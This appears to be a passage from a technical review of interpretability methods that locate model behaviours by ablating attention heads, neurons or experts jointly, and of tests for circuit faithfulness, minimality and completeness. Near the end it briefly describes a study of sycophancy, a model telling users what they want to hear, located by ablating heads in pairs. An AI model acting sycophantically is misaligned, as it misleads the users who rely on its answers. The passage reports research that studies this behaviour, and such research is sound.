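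Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if its gradient rank is at least six places higher than its ablation rank, and a "Hidden Hero" if the reverse is true. In the sorting networks, ablating the Bloats individually lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In two of the ten networks, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero. In another, it lowered accuracy by 14 points, not much more than the average single-component loss of 9.

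Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this figure compares the joint loss with the average individual loss. If the effects were additive, the joint loss would equal the sum of the individual losses. For two Bloats with average effects, that sum would be 6.2 points, and the joint loss would be about seven times as large. The ratio would be smaller for a larger group.

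Ye also concludes that the gradient overvalues Bloats, but the sorting results suggest the opposite when choosing a set to ablate together. Ablating the top two Bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the top two Heroes, so the components that individual ablation ranked low were jointly more important. The gradient is still not a reliable way to detect redundancy, because in these networks it was larger in early layers regardless of a component's importance, and on the reversal task the Heroes mattered more.

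### Correcting the gradient

Kramár and colleagues corrected two errors that make attribution patching miss important units. The first arises in attention. A head scores each available token by comparing the current token's *query* with that token's *key*, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. When one weight is close to 1, a small change hardly moves it, so the gradient is near zero, even though replacing the whole query or key might shift attention to another token. Their correction recalculates the attention weights after the replacement and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

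The second error comes from effects that cancel. Suppose a unit raises the measure by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the gradient through a layer has the same effect on the estimate as holding the layer's output at its clean value, so this method can also identify some units that self-repair would hide.

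Neither correction solves redundancy, because both estimate the effect of patching one unit at a time. Even a perfect estimate would be zero for each head in the OR network.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, a method that changes the gradient to approximate a joint ablation. It mainly targets redundancy within a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Ablating the attention score of either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

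The gradient fails for the same reason. If $s_j$ is the weight on token $j$, and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, then the derivative with respect to the underlying score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. When the tokens with substantial weights all carry equally useful information, the gain and the loss cancel, and the derivative is close to zero.

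During the backward pass, GIM recalculates the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third token has a weight of about 0.009 at the normal temperature of 1 and 0.063 at the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues used. The right-hand side of the formula for the first token rises from about 0.004 to 0.030, because the comparison with the less useful token now has more weight.

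GIM also treats the normalisation divisor as fixed and corrects a form of double counting in products. Suppose a network multiplies $4X$ by $5X$ and $X$ is 3. The product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero changes it by 180. A gradient estimate gives 360 because it counts the change in each factor separately, and GIM halves this estimate to 180.

On a benchmark of circuits in four language models, GIM averaged 2.13 on a score of how well circuits of different sizes preserve a model's performance. The next-best gradient method averaged 1.56, and random selection averaged 0.27. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, patching connections individually scored slightly higher than GIM, at 2.30 against 2.24. On the benchmark's other measure, GIM was about level with an earlier gradient method.

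The temperature change may account for little of the improvement. Edin and colleagues tested each part of GIM on the related problem of finding important input words. In Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the temperature change reduced the main score only from 0.69 to 0.68, while removing the normalisation correction reduced it to 0.36. They also acknowledge that GIM assumes a perturbation will affect all the interacting attention scores, which may be false. The temperature change deals with redundant tokens within one head, so it is not a general solution to redundancy between heads.

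### Dividing a joint effect among the units

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a rule for dividing a group's joint result among its members. To apply it to ablation, imagine removing the units one after another until none is left, and recording the extra damage each time. A unit's Shapley value is the average extra damage from removing it, over every possible order. For $n$ units, with $E(S)$ as the effect of ablating the set $S$, it is

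$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{E(S \cup \{i\}) - E(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is here the set of all the units. The three-unit example has six orders:

| Order of removal | Damage from A | Damage from B | Damage from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
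| C, A, B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Single-unit ablation gives effects of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for the third unit, but all three have a Shapley value of 0.5. For A and B, this is the unit's own effect of 0.1 plus half of their interaction of 0.8. In general, the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the units involved.

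In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) justify the rule by the conditions it satisfies. The values add up to the total, a unit that never changes the result gets zero, and interchangeable units get equal values. If the measure is the sum of two others, each unit's value is the sum of its values on those two. No other rule meets all these conditions. They are reasonable requirements for sharing credit, but they do not show that the network divides the work equally.

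A set of 144 heads can be removed in more than 10²⁴⁹ orders, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Ghorbani and Zou did this for the 17,216 filters (pattern detectors) of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They stopped removing filters once the network's accuracy had collapsed, because later removals could have little further effect. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

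Ablating the ten filters with the highest values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters had no effect. Choosing filters by their values therefore finds a set whose ablation reduces accuracy, but the comparison with random filters does not show whether single-unit ablation would also have found such a set.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, 2025) applied the same principle to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 experts (alternative MLPs). They treated each expert as a unit and calculated its value for arithmetic, naming the language of a sentence, and recalling capital cities. One expert in the first layer had a very high value for all three tasks. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 percentage points from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer caused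 no significant drop.

They then tested the arithmetic values on school maths problems, which the intact model solved about 65% of the time. Removing the 40 highest-valued experts reduced accuracy to zero, and removing the 70 lowest-valued ones reduced it by 14 points. A large group of units can therefore matter even when each has a low value. Part of the 14-point loss may come from the change of task, since experts that contribute little to plain sums may still help the model read a word problem.

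Dixit and colleagues also calculated values for 200 neurons in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Ablating the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance level in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without it. The penalty had concentrated the computation in fewer neurons, so how many neurons a researcher needs to ablate together depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

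### What one number per unit hides

Each head has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both the OR and AND networks, so a researcher cannot tell from these values alone whether either head is enough or both are needed.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give each unit three numbers instead. They start with the chosen units ablated and measure how much restoring unit $i$ helps when some set $C$ of the others has already been restored. Call this gain $G(i \mid C)$. The *unique* part is the smallest gain in any context. The *redundant* part is the gain from restoring the unit first, minus that smallest gain. The *synergistic* part is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain from restoring the unit first:

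$$U_i = \min_C G(i \mid C)$$

$$R_i = G(i \mid \varnothing) - U_i$$

$$S_i = \max_C G(i \mid C) - G(i \mid \varnothing)$$

These numbers distinguish units with identical Shapley values:

| Unit | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B in the three-unit example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C in the three-unit example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either head in the OR network | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
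| Either head in the AND network | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Aghilar and colleagues used mean ablation to test all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the IOI circuit. Name mover 9.6 had a redundant part of 1.368 and a synergistic part of 0.038. Its unique part was −1.214, which means restoring it made the model worse in at least one context. S-inhibition head 8.6 had a larger synergistic part (1.348) than redundant part (0.147).

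They say that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 are nearly invisible when patched individually, but they measured this by restoring one head while the other nine remained ablated. In the ordinary single-unit ablations by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, all three were among the top 12 of the 144 heads. The three-part scores reveal interactions that a single score does not show, but a researcher could have noticed these heads without them.

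The three numbers can show that a unit has substitutes or partners, but not which units they are, so Aghilar and colleagues also scored pairs. Duplicate-token and induction heads were redundant with each other (0.226, with no synergy), as expected of two routes for a similar signal. Induction and S-inhibition heads were mainly synergistic (0.383, with redundancy of 0.003). Within their own group, however, the name movers had more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165). Each pair score is the largest value in any context, so a single unusual combination can determine it.

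Pair scores can also miss mechanisms that involve three units. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for a network whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, while others assign each pair a misleading share of the three-way interaction. Aghilar and colleagues' method gives each input a synergistic part of 0.5, but calculating this exactly requires a run for every combination of units, so each additional unit doubles the number of runs.

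### Fitting scores to random joint ablations

A cheaper approach is to ablate many random sets and fit a simple model to the results. For each set, let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is ablated and 0 otherwise. Linear regression then finds the weights $\beta_i$ that best predict the measure:

$$Y \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

A strongly negative weight means that performance tends to be lower when unit $i$ is ablated. Shah and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, component attribution via regression (COAR), in 2024.

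Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, used joint ablation alongside single-unit ablation because large language models often change little when one component is removed. They ablated whole attention and MLP layers in eight models to test whether the layers that help a model answer a question also determine its confidence, as estimated by a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Accuracy and estimated confidence largely responded to the same interventions. They took this as evidence that models derive their confidence from the process of answering rather than from a separate mechanism.

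If the researcher ablates every unit independently with probability $p$, then with enough samples the expected damage attributed to unit $i$, which is $-\beta_i$, approaches

$$\sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p^{|R|}\, I(R \cup \{i\})$$

The sum includes every interaction that involves the unit. An interaction with a set $R$ counts only when the random ablation removes all of $R$, which happens with probability $p^{|R|}$. The ablation rate therefore determines how well the method detects redundancy:

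| Unit | 5% of units ablated | 10% ablated | 50% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B in the three-unit example | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| C in the three-unit example | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of three redundant units with a joint effect of 1 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

At low ablation rates, the scores are close to those from single-unit ablation. Raising the rate exposes more redundancy, but a language model with half of its heads missing may fail at every task, leaving no differences to measure.

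Kramár and colleagues tested a similar estimator, which takes the average effect of patching random sets that contain a unit and subtracts the average effect of patching random sets that don't. They found that attribution patching located important units with less compute. But they defined importance as the effect of patching one unit, so their comparison didn't measure how well a method finds units that matter only jointly.

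In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of runs by assuming that only a few heads matter for a given capability. Ordinary regression needs at least as many measurements as weights, which means 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B, with one weight per head. Bair and colleagues instead used the Lasso, which penalises non-zero weights and so favours explanations involving few heads. They also balanced the random sets so that every head was ablated in a similar number of runs. This let them choose five heads after 100 or 200 evaluations, each on a set of questions.

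They compared this with ranking all the heads once and with choosing them in steps. The table shows how many percentage points the model's score fell when they ablated the five chosen heads together.

| Capability | Single ranking (1,024 evaluations) | Stepwise choice (5,120 evaluations) | Balanced random sets (100 or 200 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
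| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

Choosing heads stepwise caused the most damage in all four tests, which suggests that interactions affected which heads were best. Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise, but their random sets can still capture some. The random sets nearly matched the stepwise search on swearing with one twenty-fifth of the compute, but did worse than the single ranking on rhyming.

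The effects were also fairly specific. Over three repetitions with 100 evaluations, ablating the five maths heads lowered the maths score by an average of 40.6 points and the mean score on four general tests by only 1.0. Ablating the same heads lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points.

However, the lists of heads were unstable. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average only a third of the five maths heads chosen by the single ranking, and with 300 it found 53%. Bair and colleagues explain that ablating two of the heads causes most of the damage, lowering the maths score by 35 points. The other three places on the list may therefore go to heads of little importance. Earlier research had found that the two important heads attend to the first and second numbers in a sum. In preliminary experiments, the model also performed poorly when the researchers kept only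 the selected heads, so those heads are necessary but not sufficient.

The searches also found "universal" heads, which many capabilities depend on. Ablating one such head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths performance by 81.3 points, coding by 63.4 and general performance by 37.9. On one coding test, the damaged model answered every question with the same prime-checking function. Bair and colleagues removed these heads from the lists for individual capabilities. Otherwise, a search for the most damaging set could select heads that, much like the super weight, the whole model depends on.

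ProxySPEX, a related method, estimates interactions between heads as well as their separate effects. Ablating the five heads it selected with 500 evaluations lowered the maths score by 41.9 points, while Bair and colleagues' method achieved a drop of 41.1 points with 300 evaluations. Bair and colleagues conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. But ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 evaluations for a search of similar size, and the comparison covered only one task in one model.

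### Learning a set of heads

An optimisation procedure can also adjust every head at once. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1. They leave the trained weights unchanged and adjust the gates by gradient descent so that the model predicts the target text as well as possible.

A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or nothing may have pushed the gate to close. Nam and colleagues therefore first fit the gates without extra pressure. Starting from those values, they fit the gates twice more, once gently pushing them all towards 1 and once pushing them towards 0.

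| Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head helps with the task |
| Low | Low | The head interferes with the task |
| High | Low | The head is irrelevant |

The method needs only examples of the task, not matched prompts, and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. It changes all the gates together, so the result accounts for joint effects.

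Redundant heads can still receive different labels. When either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR pair), pushing the gates towards 0 can close either head but not both, much as a noising search keeps only one input to an OR gate. The open head is then labelled helpful and the closed one irrelevant, and a different starting point might reverse the labels.

Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from ten random starting points in four Llama models and found this kind of pattern. The table gives the range across the models.

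| Task | Heads that helped in all ten fits | Heads that helped in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7% to 1.5% | 68% to 73% |
| Common sense | 3.0% to 18.7% | 57% to 75% |
| Maths | 18.3% to 38.3% | 74% to 81% |

They conclude that models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may be noise from the fitting, since ten fits give each head ten chances to count as helpful. Under either explanation, a set from one fit may be enough for the task without being the only such set, so ablating it in the full model may do little damage. Combining the sets from several fits gives a better list of candidates for a joint ablation.

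Kramár and colleagues describe another kind of search, which divides the units into blocks, patches each block as a whole, and splits up the blocks with large effects. This avoids testing every unit individually, and it can detect redundant units in the same block. If redundant units are in different blocks, each block may appear unimportant.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Joint effects it can detect | Runs needed | Output | Main failure |
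|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-unit ranking | None | One per unit | One score per unit | Redundant units score near zero |
| Gradient ranking | None, unless a correction such as GIM approximates them | Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, before any corrections | One score per unit | Redundancy and flat regions hide important units |
| Stepwise choice | Those with units already chosen | Number of units times size of set | A set | The first member of a redundant group may never be chosen |
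| Shapley values | All, as an average | Thousands of samples per unit in large networks | One score per unit | Substitutes and partners can have the same score |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts | All, through the extreme cases | $2^n$ for $n$ units | Three scores per unit | Exact calculation is feasible only for small groups |
| Random ablations with regression | Those that the ablation rate makes common enough | 100 to 300 evaluations for about 1,000 heads, if few matter | One score per unit | Large redundant groups rarely disappear together |
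| Learned gates | Those that affect the fitted set | Minutes of optimisation, repeated from several starting points | Gates that define a set | Each fit may keep a different substitute |

To save compute, researchers often rank the units first and measure interactions only among the top-ranked ones. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) did this for 184 pairs of highly ranked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The summed interactions on a prompt had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.18 with what the paper calls the single-neuron deficit, apparently the effect that the separate scores failed to explain. The paper takes the interactions to be noise and defends ranking neurons by their separate effects.

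That conclusion holds at most for the neurons on the shortlist. A neuron with a perfect substitute would have scored near zero, so it would not have been included in the pair test. The correlations also don't show that the interactions were small, because positive and negative ones can cancel when added.

A shortlist can still reveal partial redundancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by ablating 96 heads separately and then selected pairs. Two heads in layer 22 had the strongest separate effects, but based on the pair ablations, the paper describes them and a third head as mutually substitutable. The two heads reached the shortlist because their substitutes were imperfect, so ablating either one still had a measurable effect. Units with perfect substitutes have no separate effect, so finding them requires drawing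 part of the shortlist at random or from a method that ablates several units in the same run.

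## Testing whether a joint ablation has localised the behaviour

The main objection to joint ablation is that removing enough of a network breaks any behaviour, so damage alone does not show that the ablated units were the behaviour's mechanism. For example, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small stops it from choosing the right name, but this does not localise the task.

The objection combines several complaints that researchers can test separately. Ablating the set may do damage only because the set is large, or because every task needs it. The set may include idle units or leave out important ones. The replacement values may also cause damage themselves.

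### Random sets of the same size

A researcher can ablate random sets with the same number of units to measure how much damage comes from the size of the set alone. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* did this in seven language models for 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A "unit" in this study is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so Mistral-7B has 131,072 units.

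The researchers used half of the pairs to find the units whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Share of units ablated | Selected units | Random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
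| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |

In the last row, ablating random units causes 84% as much damage as ablating the chosen ones, so most of the loss comes from how many units are missing rather than which ones. Without this control, that row would look like the best evidence because it has the largest loss.

The less specialised units in the top 5% could explain why the ratio shrank, but not why the difference shrank too, since the top 5% includes all of the top 1%. If general damage simply added to the specific damage, the difference should have stayed about the same or grown. The two kinds of damage probably overlap, because once a model gets a pair wrong from general damage, losing the specialised units cannot make it wrong again. Guessing also scores 50%, so the two losses must converge as accuracy approaches that level. The 5% ablation is therefore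 too large to show whether the behaviour is spread evenly over the network.

The results also vary between models, which the averages don't show. Ablating the top 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76, so the evidence of localisation is much weaker for some models than for others.

A random control may need to match the tested set in more than size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100 of its random sets. However, randomly scattered connections may not form a path from input to output, which would make them easy to beat. For sets of heads, a fairer control draws the same number from each layer as the tested set, much as the tests of backup heads matched their random sets by depth.

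Comparing the chosen set with random sets also favours the chosen set because it was selected by a search, and the most damaging of thousands of candidates will look unusual partly by luck. Testing the chosen set on new prompts removes much of this advantage. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds a control that exchanges the labels within matched pairs and repeats the whole selection procedure to measure how large an effect the search finds by chance. The paper points out that passing this test doesn't show that a set is minimal or unique.

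### Damage to other tasks

As with the super weight, a comparison with random sets does not expose units that every task needs, so researchers also measure the damage to other tasks. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores a set $S$ by

$$\text{selectivity} = D_{\text{target}}(S) - \max_{t \neq \text{target}} D_t(S)$$

where $D_t(S)$ is the damage to task $t$, measured as the fall in the log probability of the right answer. The formula subtracts the largest damage to any other task because an average could hide one control task that the ablation had ruined.

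Quirke selected a set of five heads for each of six kinds of prompt in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 18 sets, 13 were clearly selective, two also caused broader damage when ablated, and three failed. The table shows three of the sets.

| Model and task | Damage to the task | Largest damage to another task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.161 |
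| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 |

Ablating the Mistral set damaged arithmetic almost six times as much as ablating the Llama set, but it damaged another task just as much as arithmetic. Most of this damage came from one head in the first layer. Ablating that head alone caused damage of 0.877 with a selectivity of only 0.001, while each of the other four caused less than 0.09. Ranking the heads by damage alone would therefore have put the least selective one first.

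Whether heads look selective can also depend on the measure. Qwen's arithmetic heads looked selective by log probability, where the effect of ablation was 0.364 for arithmetic and 0.051 for the controls. But when Quirke counted exact answers, ablation lowered the share correct by 9.2 percentage points for arithmetic and by up to 10.0 for the controls, with most of the control losses on clock times. Adding hours to a time is a kind of arithmetic, so this control may share the mechanism under study. A researcher has to decide which tasks count as unrelated before running the test, since that choice is part of the claim.

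### Idle members

Adding an idle head to a necessary set leaves the set necessary. A researcher must therefore test whether each member belongs. Let $F(C)$ be the average score when the units in $C$ work normally and all others within the scope of the claim are ablated. Wang and colleagues call a circuit $C$ *minimal* if, for every member $v$, there is some subset $K$ of the other members for which

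$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F\big(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})\big) \right|$$

is large. In other words, each unit must matter in at least one situation, possibly one in which other members are already missing.

The OR network shows why the test must include these other situations. Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit of the two redundant heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and an idle head $D$.

| Already ablated | Output | After also ablating $A_1$ | After also ablating $D$ |
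|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the researcher tests each head only in the full circuit, as in the first row, $A_1$ and $A_2$ look as unnecessary as $D$. Discarding all three would leave nothing that can produce the output. The second row shows that $A_1$ belongs in the circuit, while $D$ has no effect in any situation.

For most heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's class as $K$, and they searched more carefully when that had little effect. For every head, they found a subset that gave a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold. It is only about 0.04 logits, and a search over many of the more than 33 million possible subsets for each head could find an effect that small by chance. A suitable threshold would come from adding random heads to the circuit and finding their best scores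 with the same search.

Searching for the smallest circuit that works is a different test, and it can discard redundant members. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gave eight models further training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. On the IOI task, removing the resulting circuit left a median accuracy of 52%, while removing the same number of random connections left 98%. But only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered individually. In seven cases the circuit was small enough to test every subset, and in five of those a smaller subset was still faithful. The connections outside that subset might be idle or might be substitutes for ones inside it.

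### Missing members

A set can be necessary and free of idle members but still contain only part of the mechanism. The test for *sufficiency* is to ablate everything outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the result as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything in scope ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. Wang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87%.

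Sufficiency is open to a similar objection to necessity, since any behaviour survives if the researcher keeps enough of the network. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore measures circuits at many sizes and gives more weight to good results from small ones. It scores sufficiency, necessity and specificity separately. Its necessity score, called "kill", is 1 when removing the circuit has the same effect as removing every candidate unit. The score can exceed 1, as it would for the IOI circuit, so a higher score isn't always better.

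A sufficient circuit may still leave out redundant units, as a circuit containing only $A_1$ from the OR network does. Wang and colleagues added *completeness* to catch such omissions. A circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its members,

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

is small. The circuit must respond to damage as the full model does. Ablating $A_1$ reduces the proposed circuit's output to 0, while the full network still outputs 1 because of $A_2$, so the gap of 1 reveals that something is missing. When $K$ is empty, the test reduces to comparing the intact circuit with the intact model.

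Wang and colleagues tested whether completeness adds anything in practice by building a simpler IOI circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But when they removed whole classes of heads or random subsets of heads from both the circuits and the full model, the simpler circuit performed much worse than the full model, while the 26-head circuit stayed close to it.

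Wang and colleagues then searched for the worst subsets by adding one head at a time. They found gaps of up to 3.09 logits for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own definition. The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not usually interpret them.

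Some later papers define completeness differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a circuit is complete if ablating it has about the same effect as ablating the whole model. This tests necessity, but it can miss a redundant unit that Wang and colleagues' definition would detect.

### Scores that depend on the method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how uncertain these tests were by keeping the IOI circuit fixed and changing how everything else was ablated. The original score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages at every token position where the circuit did not include them. Some reasonable alternatives gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

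Ablating individual connections gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing ablated values with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score. The version that best matched the original hypothesis treated connections and positions separately. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

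The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model leads by 4 logits on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit leads by 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI data, along with extreme scores on some prompts. A circuit can therefore get a good average score by doing too little on some prompts and too much on others.

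They concluded that the ablation method partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the components that determine that the next word should be a name. Replacing outputs with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) likewise reports that good scores were easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but that patching led to less complete circuits.

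Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- *Independence*: after removal of the circuit, the model's scores no longer vary with the intact model's scores from prompt to prompt.
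- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing a connection from a random path added for comparison.

The tests covered two compiled circuits, whose correct structure is known, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The four include the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences; the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code; and the greater-than circuit, which completes dates.

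| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The failures do not mean the circuits are arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large circuit drawn from the rest of the network.

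The strict tests also have problems. A circuit fails the equivalence test if it scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test detected no significant departure, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss a real one.

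The minimality test removes one connection from an otherwise whole circuit, so two connections that can fully replace each other both appear unnecessary. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the greater-than circuit's had little effect on faithfulness. Some of those connections may have been backups, and checking completeness before and after removing them would help to show whether they were.

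Later work has adopted parts of both papers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros. Neither 2024 paper settled which method is correct, and a faithfulness score still means little without a description of how the researcher obtained it.

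### Damage from the replacement values

The effect of a replacement value depends on how later layers use the unit's output. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 or 6 equally often, a later layer copies it to the output, and the loss is the squared error from the original value. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 5, which is always wrong by 1, so the loss is 1. A value from a random prompt is correct half of the time and wrong by 2 the other half, for an average loss of 2. Zero ablation gives a loss of 16 or 36, an average of 26. All three methods remove the same information about the prompt, but the average loss is 26 times higher with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

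Zero and mean ablation can disagree about whether a head needs an input. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled network with one working attention head, which calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The only information the head uses from one of its connections is each token's position. Setting that connection to zero destroys this information, so the head appears to need the connection. Resampling from another prompt or using the mean at each position preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary.

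Ablating more units at once can make it more likely that their replacement values form a combination the intact network never produces. For example, a group of units might all be at +1 for a singular subject and all at −1 for a plural one, with the two kinds of subject equally common. If a researcher resamples each unit from a different prompt, two units will differ half of the time, and eight will all match only once in 128 times. Replacing each unit's value with its average sets them all to 0, which never happens in the intact network. Resampling the whole group from one prompt keeps its values consistent with one another, but they may still be inconsistent with the units that the researcher left alone.

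*Circuit Condensation* found results consistent with this. It built its circuits by replacing everything outside them with values from a corrupted prompt. When it used average values instead, two of its docstring circuits fell to 0% accuracy, although a third still scored 92%. Circuits that withstood such changes usually kept most of the network, so fewer replaced values reached them. This is indirect evidence, because the circuits also differed in other ways.

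The control sets need the same replacement values as the selected set. In the study of grammatical phenomena, replacing the top 1% of units with averages lowered performance by 7.88 points, close to the 7.61 points with zeros. But the drop from ablating random units rose from 1.68 points with zeros to 5.82 with averages, so the ratio between the two drops fell from 4.5 to 1.4. Comparing selected units under one method with random units under the other would give the wrong answer.

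Sometimes the choice of replacement values makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model learns from examples to add 1 to every sum. Replacing the outputs of a set of heads with zeros, averages or values matched to each prompt reduced accuracy on this task to 0%, and in all three cases the model returned to giving the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Ordinary addition therefore stayed intact, which also serves as a specificity control. However, accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it could hide smaller differences between the methods.

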